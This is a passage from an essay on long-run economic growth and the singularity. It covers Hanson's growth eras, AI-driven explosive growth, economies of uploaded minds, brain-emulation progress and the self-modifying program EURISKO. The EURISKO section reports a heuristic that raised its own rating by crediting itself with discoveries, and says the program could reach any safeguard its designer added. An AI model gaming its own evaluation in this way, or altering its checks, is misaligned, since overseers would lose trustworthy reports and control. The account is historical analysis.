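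*"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026"* (1960) proposed that governments cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, perhaps by heavily taxing families with more than two children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *"Another Doomsday?"* (2026). Some governments tried to reduce births, China's most forcibly, but fertility also fell in many countries that applied no such pressure.

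People still have ideas and ideas still raise output, but the feedback loop broke because extra output no longer produces extra people. The cause was a change in behaviour, not famine or a lack of space. The formula left this change out and so could not predict it, despite fitting two thousand years of data extremely well.

World population growth also counts against Hall's claim that feedback loops produce exponentials. The population was about 0.58 billion in the 1690s. It took roughly 140 years to double, then about 105 years, and then a little over 40. That is clearly faster than exponential, although it lasted for only about three doublings. It is less clear how much of this growth came from ideas. Yakovenko finds that the speed of population growth roughly quadrupled around 1700 and attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. People needed ideas such as the steam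 engine to use coal, but they were also depleting a stock of energy that had taken millions of years to build up.

Yakovenko modifies the hyperbola so that population peaks in 2030 instead of going to infinity. His fitted maximum is 8.23 billion, which the UN's count has already passed, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. He took the shape of the peak from a standard technique in quantum physics. It makes the decline mirror the rise, but nothing about how families have children requires that symmetry.

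### Is the ancient growth real?

Kremer's evidence went back a million years. In his regression, annual population growth was higher by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, which is close to what the 1960 formula implies. He also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated several populations, which then developed separately for thousands of years. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have ended up with the best technology. In the passage that Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes, the Old World comes first, the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, come second, and mainland Australia comes third. Tasmania, a little smaller than Ireland, lacked even bone needles and the boomerang.

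The comparison covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. It supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but we can't use it to determine whether p is 2 or 1.2.

That depends on the population figures, and Ben Garfinkel doubts they are reliable enough. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Among several archaeological datasets, he found the best-grounded ones weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Growth certainly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. He also found that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic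 growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

A long comment on Garfinkel's post accepted much of this. The apparent speed-up between the years 1 and 1500 could vanish if the estimate for the year 1 were wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the real error may be larger. But the commenter argued that discarding bad data should leave us uncertain rather than make us favour sudden jumps. Growth also kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are much better, and a few separate exponentials fit that period badly.

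Another commenter on the same post objects that Garfinkel tests too narrow a claim. In Kremer's model, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, but growth is still hyperbolic if the rate rises with size raised to any fixed power above zero. The commenter estimated that power at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which makes p about 1.55. Garfinkel could therefore be right about Kremer's model even if growth was far from exponential.

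In Yakovenko's more recent fit, population grows exponentially until about 3000 BC, doubling in a little under 2,000 years, and then growth gradually accelerates. By 1700 the fitted doubling time is below 800 years. This looks like a compromise between the two camps, but his early figures come from a historical database and are open to the same complaint. Interpolating between two guesses would also produce a smooth exponential lasting seven thousand years.

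### Hanson's three eras

Hanson reads the same history as a series of exponentials with abrupt switches between them. He first worked on it for an unexpected reason. Hanson (2000) wanted to know whether very long-run history could justify the high share prices of the time. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output over such a long period, where earlier writers had used population. His later article in IEEE Spectrum gives these figures:

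| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 when he wrote | about 60-fold |
| Next, if the jump is of similar size | a week to a month | | 60- to 250-fold |

(The doubling times in the last row are Hanson's own and are shorter than the speed-ups beside them imply.) Each switch took much less time than one doubling in the previous era. Hanson thought that fire, writing and computers mattered a great deal but had not changed the growth rate in this way. If the number of doublings per era stays similar, the next switch is already due. He got a date around 2075 by making a comparison with the growth of animal brains, which in his account doubled 16 times before humans appeared. There would be little warning,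 because if the next switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations. Two years after that, it might have grown a million-fold.

Three eras provide only two jumps, which is very little to extrapolate from. Hanson said it would be foolish to be confident that the pattern will continue and also foolish to ignore it. The data he used, estimates of world output by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, don't clearly favour his reading either. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the same estimates appear to show growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model. A smooth hyperbola or several exponentials can fit a long curve, but the exponentials have more parameters to adjust.

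Hall accepted the eras but not the equal jumps in growth rate between them. If every era lasts ten doublings and each is 60 times as fast as the last, the industrial era takes 150 years, the next takes two and a half years, and the one after that takes 15 days. All later eras together would fit into a few hours, and growth would reach infinity. In Hall's version, each jump is about a quarter of the size of the last, from 250 to 60 to 15. This avoids infinite growth and produces his forecast of yearly doublings.

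He also based that forecast on the argument in the Foresight Institute essay that each revolution begins with an advance in handling information, and that the economy later grows at the same pace. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 15 years from the 1700s on, long before the industrial economy did. Computers and the internet double in about a year, so the next economy might too. Science and industry are the only measured match for this pattern, since nobody can measure how fast early writing spread.

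Hall stopped his series at the 15-fold jump. The next jump would be about fourfold, cutting the doubling time to roughly three months. If the era of yearly doublings also lasted ten doublings, this jump would come a decade after that era began. Smaller jumps do remove the infinity, but under Hall's rule the economy wouldn't settle at one doubling a year.

### Why one invention rarely speeds up the whole economy

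Neither extrapolation explains what would cause the next jump. In his 1998 paper on investment, Hanson had already considered what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow much faster.

In the model, people can use capital, including skills and knowledge as well as machines, to make things to consume or to make more capital. They prefer to have things now. They are also less willing to save when they expect to be much richer later, so fast growth makes them demand a higher return. With Hanson's standard assumption about attitudes to risk, this gives

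y = (d − n) / (i − s)

Total growth is s times y, where s is the share of capital that people devote to making more capital and y is the yearly return on the worst project that anyone undertakes. People discount the future at a rate d of about 3% a year, and population growth, n, was then 1.4%. An investor keeps only a fraction i of a project's benefits, because others can copy a good idea. Hanson set i at 50%, somewhat arbitrarily.

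| Share of capital making more capital (s) | Return on the worst project (y) | Growth of the world economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 10% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

When s is low, better technology mostly leads people to invest a little more. As s approaches 50%, people will invest hardly any more, whatever the return, so further improvements in technology instead produce higher returns and much faster growth. Hanson estimates that s was 13% of the way to its limit in 1750, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. He dated the fast mode by extending a straight line through the later figures, which reaches the limit around 2150. The estimate for 1750 is very crude, and the limit depends on his guess about i.

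Hanson argues that a brilliant invention does not raise growth directly just by making some projects enormously profitable, because investors race to be first. Many firms spent heavily to win control of the market for PC operating systems before Microsoft gained it, along with the very profitable opportunities it brought. In general, somebody starts a project as soon as it looks barely worth doing, and the race uses up the extra profit that waiting would have brought. Growth therefore depends on the return on the worst project still worth doing. If that return is 10% and an invention doubles the return on only the best tenth of projects, the return on the worst one stays at 10%.

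A technology must improve almost every kind of investment to raise growth a great deal, and bottlenecks make this hard. Hanson wrote that even if power stations produced electricity for almost nothing, consumers would save little at first, because most of the price covers delivery. Cheap computers are of limited use to a business without people who understand both computers and the business, and training such people takes years.

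No technology had met the condition by 1998. Hanson reviewed the candidates again in the later article. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction were each a small part of a rich economy. Even molecular manufacturing would mainly make capital cheaper for an industry that accounted for less than a tenth of US output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, so a machine that could do most human work would improve nearly every project, including the worst. Hanson used the model to argue against the claims of technological enthusiasts, but it also implies that human-level AI is the technology most likely to prove them right.

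### Has growth started to speed up?

World output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, according to figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison that Hanson cites. The figures show no visible effect from any single technology and little evidence that growth was accelerating.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for less obvious signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that ever-cheaper computing can speed up the whole economy only if information can readily replace other things, either in what people buy or in how firms produce it. In that case, people should spend a growing share of their money on information goods, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, especially computers and software, and productivity growth should accelerate. Most of his tests, including the one for productivity, were negative. A few indicators, such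 as capital's share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that he put the turning point on the order of a century away.

Nordhaus's data end before the recent boom in AI investment. World growth has shown no obvious break since. In 2024 output grew a little over 3%, which would double it in about 21 years. If anything, this is slower than Hanson's 15-year doubling time.

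This is good evidence that a general acceleration hasn't begun, but weaker evidence about the next decade. The commenter who replied to Garfinkel imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. Once this part makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later about ten. Four doublings earlier, it would have been less than 1% of the economy and would have added a few tenths of a point, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. Nordhaus's tests would detect a gradual acceleration more reliably than a small, fast-growing sector.

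### Could AI restore the loop?

Tom Davidson, who later defended the singularity hypothesis with Kirk-Giannini, examined the question in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year, enough to double it in about two years and eight months.

His main argument starts from the fact that, since birth rates fell, economies no longer turn extra output into more workers. They can still turn it into more machines and buildings, but if machines double and the workforce stays the same, output less than doubles. AI systems that could do all the work people do would change this, because firms could use the proceeds of last year's output to build more of them. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers would then double output even without new ideas, so p would be 1. Any improvement in technology from the additional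 research would raise p further. If technology gets 7% better each time the inputs double, p is 1.1.

The same models also give reason to doubt that growth will continue at its present rate. In many of them, output per person keeps rising only because the number of researchers does. With fewer births, the number of researchers eventually stops growing and progress slows, unless AI systems do the research instead. Steady exponential growth depends on a balance between factors, and Davidson found no convincing theory of why that balance should hold.

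Davidson weighed this against the steady growth of the richest economies. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, even as electrification, mass education and computers spread, each of which might have seemed likely to change the rate. New ideas also get harder to find, and people might remain necessary for some essential tasks, which would then limit everything else. He still concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible if AI could replace human workers across the board.

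Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar view in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) after considering nine objections to explosive growth, most of which they found unlikely to be decisive. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how severe the physical bottlenecks in production would be, how much abilities beyond the human level are worth, and how quickly automation would spread.

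The last of these matters even if AI never takes over every task. Suppose a tenth of all work always needs people, and the economy can't do without it. If everybody moves into that tenth while AI does the rest, output can rise about tenfold before the shortage of people stops it. That means growth of about 26% a year if the rise takes ten years, which is close to Davidson's threshold, but only 2.3% a year if it takes a century.

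## An economy of uploaded minds

Robin Hanson was studying an economy that could manufacture its own workers more than twenty-five years before Davidson asked whether AI could do without human labour. The workers in his scenario were uploads, also called emulations or "ems". Uploading could start three different feedback loops:

- **Copying.** Factories make computers, uploads run on the computers and do paid work, and the proceeds buy more factories and more computers.
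- **Speed.** Uploads design faster computers, move to them, and design the next ones sooner.
- **Improvement.** Uploads edit their own minds or pick out the best copies, and the better minds look for further improvements.

Copying needs no new inventions once uploading works. The speed loop needs hardware that keeps getting better, and the improvement loop needs some knowledge of how a brain produces thought.

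### Workers that factories can build

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that people would learn to copy brains before they learned to write human-level AI. He compared uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Engineers would need good models of small units, such as brain cells and the connections between them, but not a theory of how the whole brain thinks.

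His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. If lawyers earn enough, the copy can borrow money to buy its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so the number of uploads can grow as fast as factories make computers, provided somebody lends the money.

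Each copy also competes with the others for work. Hanson expected copying to continue until lawyers' wages fell close to the lowest wage that any capable upload would accept. Copies of that upload might then make up a large share of contract lawyers. Total wealth would still rise, and people who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and get richer.

Falling wages slow the copying of workers. Suppose that labour earns two-thirds of all income, as it roughly does in rich countries, and that output follows economists' standard formula for such cases. Doubling the number of workers without adding machines or buildings then raises output by 59% and cuts the wage by 21%. After ten such doublings, the wage is a tenth of what it was, and a loan that the first copies repaid in one year takes ten years to repay. Copying therefore slows unless the workers also build more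 machines and buildings.

Today's economy has the opposite problem. As Hanson explained in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), firms can add machines quickly, but skilled workers take decades to raise and train. In the same formula, doubling the machines with a fixed workforce raises output by only 26%. Growth from investment alone has an exponent p of one-third, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as long as the one before, and sustained growth depends on better technology. If factories could also make workers, p would rise to 1 without any new technology, as in Davidson's argument about AI workers.

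This loop fits Hall's sentence about positive feedback well, since it produces exponential growth and nothing faster. But Hanson thought the economy might double in a month, a week or even less. In a passage quoted in IEET's *Next Big Thing*, he attributed similar figures to "simple growth models which assume no other changes". In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on the subject, he wrote that the economy might double every few weeks.

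### Could an economy copy itself in a month?

The argument about workers and machines gives the shape of the growth but not its speed, which depends on how long an economy takes to produce equipment worth as much as what it already has. In a rich country, buildings and machines are worth very roughly three years of output. If people reinvested all output and nothing wore out, this stock would double in about two years.

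More labour per machine would shorten this. The table shows how much more labour per machine the formula requires, if we generously assume that people still reinvest everything, nothing wears out, and the computers that run the uploads cost nothing.

| Doubling time | Yearly output, as a multiple of the capital stock | Labour per machine, compared with today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0.35 | about the same |
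| 1 year | 0.7 | 3 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 24 times |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 125 times |
| 1 week | 36 | over 1,100 times |

Doubling every year looks possible on these figures. A machine that now runs forty hours a week could run for 168 if copies of the same operator took turns, which alone would supply four times the labour. Doubling every month is much less plausible. The formula implies that a lathe with 125 operators would cut metal 25 times as fast, but it wouldn't. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that self-replicating machines can raise growth sharply, but how much depends on how easily one input can replace another and on fixed inputs such as natural resources.

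In a discussion of Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), a critic wanted extraordinary evidence for a monthly doubling of the economy. A commenter replied that an upload needs only hardware, electricity and some real estate with a network connection, and that doubling these every month seemed perfectly reasonable. The reply is somewhat persuasive because houses, shops and roads make up much of today's capital, and an upload could do without most of them. But the hardware comes from chip factories, which now take years to build. Uploads would have to find much faster ways to build them, and the growth would then no longer come from fixed technology.

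Recent work on automated industry points to slower rates than Hanson's. Researchers at Forethought estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that, with current physical technology and AI doing the mental work, infrastructure could copy itself about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a more detailed method to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. The method uses American data on what 398 sectors buy from one another, how much equipment each needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. The calculated rate depends heavily on how fully firms use the equipment they own.

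An economy that doubled every year would match Hall's own forecast, through copying alone and without anyone becoming more intelligent.

### The model that gives eighteen months

Hanson's most careful calculation, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives a slower rate for a different reason. He divides the inputs to production into labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. At first only people can supply labour. Once computers are cheap enough, machines with human abilities (uploads or AI programs) can supply it too, and investors buy them until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer of the same price.

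He assumed, conservatively in his view, that technology in general improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. World output then grows by 4.3% a year before machines can do human work and by 45% afterwards, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If people keep some jobs because customers want a human to serve them, and human labour therefore retains a fifth of its former weight in production, the doubling time falls to 27 months instead.

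Most of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. When the workforce consists of computers, cheaper computers mean cheaper workers, so a trend that used to affect a small part of the economy benefits all of it. If computer prices stopped falling, the same equation would give growth of 2.9% a year before machine workers and 4.3% after, which is only about 50% faster.

Doubling every input to the economy doubles output in the 2015 paper, but raises it by only about 70% in the model, because Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together. If technology and computer prices stayed fixed, growth in the model would eventually stop, however many workers the factories could make. The result is very sensitive to this assumption about returns. When Hanson raised the weight of every input by a fifth, so that doubling them all gave about 90% more output, the doubling time after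 the arrival of machine workers fell below six months.

We have no measurement that settles which figure suits an economy of uploads. Returns usually diminish because land and raw materials don't grow along with the other inputs. According to the 2015 paper, uploads would have enormous room to grow before such limits mattered much, since they don't need farmland or a healthy environment to survive. There may be enough space for that growth, but it is less obvious that there would be enough copper or enough places to get rid of waste heat.

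In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described three separate effects. Producing workers as quickly as firms need them "could easily double or quadruple growth rates", which would mean a doubling time of about four to eight years. Falling computer prices would add to this, and so would faster innovation in computing as more people used and worked on computers. None of these effects requires machines to become more intelligent than people. Hanson derived his doubling time of a week to a month from the historical growth modes.

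The last of the three could make growth faster than exponential. Hanson added learning by doing to his model, so that technology improves with accumulated production and computers get cheaper as firms make more of them. He set the strength of the learning to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling. When he then reduced the weight of human labour in production from 0.25 to 0.241, as if machines had taken over a small part of human work, the doubling time fell to 13 months. At 0.24 no steady rate was possible, and growth kept accelerating.

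This is the clearest route in Hanson's work from copying to faster-than-exponential growth, but its numbers are hard to take seriously as a forecast. Machines have surely taken over more than a twenty-fifth of human work before now, yet growth did not jump from 4% a year to a runaway. The model produces a runaway so easily because Hanson's settings start it very close to the threshold for one. He noted that models with this kind of feedback tend to give dramatic results, and he preferred to rely on the version without it.

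### Thinking faster

An upload running on a computer twice as fast has twice as many thoughts in a day. Vinge wrote to the Extropians list in 1998 that uploading had the special virtue of sidestepping most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But in a post that Finney and colleagues include, he added that a faster clock alone gives "only weak superhumanity". The uploads would not become greater in themselves, and even if they were immortal, they would remain within the limits of the original design.

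The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) similarly distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a reply to Chalmers. If a whole society of uploads lives in a simulated world, and engineers double the speed of the computer running both, nobody inside can tell, because their clocks, conversations and sunsets all speed up together. They make the same discoveries at what seems to them the same rate, but people outside see the society achieve twice as much per year. If the speed keeps doubling at shorter and shorter intervals, outsiders observe something like a singularity while the insiders live ordinary lives.

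The situation is different when a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not. A chess player with a hundred times as long to consider each move will usually play better, so extra speed can lead to better decisions. But the player must still wait for the opponent, and More objected in the Vinge debate that a fast researcher must likewise wait for experiments.

Suppose that a project takes a person 100 weeks, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for something that thought can't hurry.

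| Speed of thought | Weeks spent thinking | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 100 weeks | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 weeks | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10.9 weeks | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10.1 weeks | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about a minute's worth | 10 weeks | 10.0 |

This is Amdahl's law, which Hall applied to economies. If a fraction f of the work can't be sped up and an upload does the rest s times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times as fast, which never exceeds 1/f. When f is 0.1, the first tenfold increase in the speed of thought speeds up the project by a factor of 5.3, the second by a further 1.7, and the third by only 1.08.

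If the feedback loop only made uploads faster, progress would therefore level off at about ten times its old pace, long before the loop reached any hardware limit. To reach a hundred times the old pace, the uploads would have to cut the waiting from ten weeks to one.

They might manage some of this. Hanson pointed out that small bodies can move faster than large ones, and calculated that a human-shaped robot about 7 millimetres tall could move some 260 times as fast as a person and carry a brain that kept up with it, if engineers could build the molecular computers proposed by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. Tiny workers could build and test tiny machines very quickly, but they couldn't make a crop ripen sooner or learn in a week whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

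Running an upload faster also costs more. If a computer that runs an upload ten times as fast costs ten times as much, the same money would pay for ten copies at normal speed. In the example, ten copies finish ten projects in 100 weeks, while one fast upload working on one project at a time finishes 5.3. The fast upload is the better choice when a result is urgent, or when it can start a second project while it waits for the first.

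Hanson gave another reason why very fast uploads might not be economical at first. Most of their colleagues would be ordinary people, and most of the equipment they managed would run at a human pace. He expected this to change as uploads became a larger share of the economy, because whole communities of them could then agree on a higher speed. The fixed part of the work therefore depends partly on who else is involved, and it would shrink as more of those people became uploads.

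### Better minds

Copying an uploaded mind or running it faster wouldn't produce ideas that the original person could never have had. For that, uploads would have to become better thinkers. In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom described a route to superintelligence with uploading as a fallback. Molecular nanotechnology would make computers more powerful than a human brain, and programmers might then use neural networks or artificial evolution to produce intelligence, perhaps within a few years. If the software proved too hard, people could upload outstanding brains and run them at high speed. If uploading also failed, the singularity would have to wait until somebody solved either problem.

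Bostrom called the uploads on this route weak superintelligences, and the argument for the route doesn't include a way for them to become strong ones. Choosing outstanding brains instead of average ones helps only to a limited extent. If an ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Searching a thousand times as many people therefore increases the advantage by only about half. Once the best person has been copied, repeating the search among existing people adds nothing.

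Copying allows a further kind of selection, because copies diverge as they learn. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson suggests training a few machine workers intensely and then copying only the best. He had already considered in 1994 how such selection would affect uploads' values. Lenders would look for capable people who were willing to work hard for little and valued life even when it was hard. An upload that regarded the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a party would take risks that others refused, and its copies would multiply. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill nearly all jobs.

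Carl Shulman (2010) developed this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. An employer could train an upload, let it rest, and save its state. Copies of the saved upload would start work fresh and motivated, and the employer would delete them when the job was done. An upload that objected to being deleted would be more expensive to use. Shulman thought such groups, which he called superorganisms, could coordinate far better than people do. He warned that they might override human values, but thought they might also help solve problems that require worldwide cooperation.

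A workforce that is always rested produces more than a tired one, but rest has a limit, so this gain comes only once. Willing copies matter more to the feedback loop as experimental subjects than as workers. Hanson noted that researchers could repeat an experiment on a mind from exactly the same starting point, though he did not advocate the experiments he had in mind, such as simulated drugs or torture. In principle, a laboratory could make a thousand copies of one upload, change each in a different way, keep the most capable, and repeat the process with that one. If the uploads ran at a hundred times human speed, a year of testing would take less than four days.

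Researchers can't run experiments like this on a living brain, which is a good reason to expect rapid progress at first. In the Vinge debate, Hanson accepted that easy modifications to uploads could produce spurts of growth. How long the spurts would last depends on how many useful changes exist and how quickly they get harder to find, and we have no data from uploads on either. As Chalmers pointed out, more accurate emulation doesn't make a mind smarter, so further progress would require researchers to understand what they had copied. Hanson thought that once people could redesign minds at that level, the era of uploads would end and prediction would become particularly difficult.

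### How close is brain emulation?

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation may copy only a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring (a connectome), a working model of every type of cell and connection, a computer powerful enough to run the emulation, and recordings of living brains to check it against.

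Mapping has made the most visible progress. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of a female fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Berg and colleagues (2025) mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has more than 160,000 neurons and includes the equivalent of a spinal cord.

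No one has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped about a cubic millimetre containing some 200,000 cells and half a billion connections, after recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal. In 2024, another team published a map of a similar volume of human cortex, made from images that took up 1.4 petabytes. A human brain is more than a million times as large, so its images at the same resolution would fill well over a billion one-terabyte disks.

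The number of neurons in the largest complete brain map doubled about nine times in the 38 years between the maps of the worm and the female fly. Reaching the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take 19 more doublings, or about 80 years at the same average pace. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the true figure could be much lower because most of the increase came in the last few years of the period. Still, the estimate is compatible with Hanson's guess in 2016 that cheap uploads might exist within perhaps a century.

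A map of the wiring isn't enough to reproduce behaviour. Researchers have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still can't predict everything the worm does. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated its neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the anatomy would suggest, partly because neurons also send chemical signals outside the mapped connections.

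The fly has given better results. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple model of the whole fly brain from its connectome and predictions of which chemical each neuron uses to signal. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. It also gave useful predictions about grooming. Because the model treats all neurons as nearly identical units, its success suggests that wiring alone determines a good deal of simple behaviour.

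In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds, and presented it as an embodied whole-brain emulation. Some people called it the first uploaded animal. The company had connected a brain model of the kind that Shiu and colleagues built to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Connecting the two was a real advance, but the paper behind the brain model lists simplifications that count against calling the result an emulation or an upload. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the electrical junctions between them, and the slower chemical signals that change an animal's state, such as hunger. Its neurons, unlike those of a living fly, are silent until stimulated. Software written for the simulated body also handles much of the detailed movement, so a realistic walk is weak evidence of a realistic brain. By the 2008 definition, the virtual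 fly is a simulation of some of a fly's behaviour.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Kuriyama and colleagues (2025) simulated a network the size of a mouse's entire cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of simulated activity took roughly half a minute to compute. They built the network from general data about mouse brains, so it didn't reproduce any particular mouse's memories or habits.

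*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews progress in recording, mapping and modelling brains since the 2008 roadmap. Emulating a human brain would require large advances in all three. Researchers would have to scan the whole brain, work out the strength of each connection from its appearance, and model how connections change as a person learns. The connections in the fly model never change, so if Hanson's contract lawyer were emulated the same way, the copies could not remember a new client's name.

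## Programs that rewrite themselves

Programs that edit themselves have existed for decades, though nobody can edit an uploaded mind yet. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on the best-known early example, EURISKO, in 1976.

### EURISKO

Lenat wrote EURISKO in response to the failure of an earlier program, AM, which explored elementary mathematics. AM took a concept such as a set, altered the few lines of code that defined it, and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to judge whether the result was worth pursuing. It got from sets to arithmetic this way. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that super-intelligent machines had suddenly seemed close, but that no generation of automated mathematicians followed. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, say AM was limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened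 up.

Lenat therefore made each heuristic in EURISKO the same kind of object as a mathematical concept, so that one heuristic could modify another. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes one case. A heuristic called H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic was to generalise anything that often worked, so the program made a looser copy of H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The copy was supposed to be relevant more often than H12 but wasn't, and EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, tested them, and kept two, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

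EURISKO became famous for its success at Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 design parameters and a fleet could include up to 100 ships, which made far too many combinations to try one by one. EURISKO started from a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, simulated battles between variants, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Lenat entered this fleet in the 1981 national tournament and won.

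Much of the design exploited loopholes. For example, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armour.

The second win is better evidence of feedback than the first. Many of the 1981 designs had become useless or illegal, but most of the general rules EURISKO had written still worked. One of them recommended nearly extreme designs, and it quickly led to a ship that played a key role in the new fleet. However, Lenat was also part of the feedback loop. Every morning he removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* mentions "some help" from him, but he put his own share of the credit at 60%.

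EURISKO did less well in mathematics. It began with fifty heuristics for the subject, and in about 500 hours it found eleven more that Lenat considered valuable. None was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers. Changes to the program's own code were riskier. EURISKO found that it could sometimes replace a slow test for equality with a faster one, but most such replacements were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat also let the program rewrite the control procedure that chose its next task, but those changes always produced bugs.

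A less obvious problem involved a new heuristic, H59, which quickly rose almost to the maximum rating. Lenat couldn't see why at first. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally made a small part of the program inaccessible to them.

In 1983 Lenat thought the main difficulty was the language in which a program stores what it knows. Many useful mathematical concepts are very short programs in LISP, the programming language he used, so a small change to one often produces another useful concept. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes mostly stopped producing anything useful. Heuristics had this problem from the start, because some were more than a page long. Lenat spent years splitting them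 into small labelled pieces, later with some help from EURISKO, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The program regularly produced good new heuristics only after this change. If he was right, a self-modifying program must keep finding new languages in which its next improvement is short.

Lenat later gave a different explanation. In a 2008 article, *The Voice of the Turtle*, he blamed the program's limited knowledge of the everyday world rather than computing time or representation. By then he had spent more than twenty years on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Both explanations come from the program's inventor, and outsiders had little evidence to check them against. According to the forum post *Found*, source code for AM, and apparently for EURISKO, has since turned up in public archives.

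### Tools that improve tools

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a program that successfully improved itself would be a new kind of feedback loop. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts.

Hanson began by noting that people use some ordinary tools to improve others, and that a chain of such improvements often leads back to the first tool. When the chain is short and each link is strong, the set can improve very quickly, but such bursts usually end soon. Hanson thought that at most three in human history had been large enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. He imagined a company called UberTool that planned to improve its own tools in such a burst, in private, and emerge when it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny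 chance of working.

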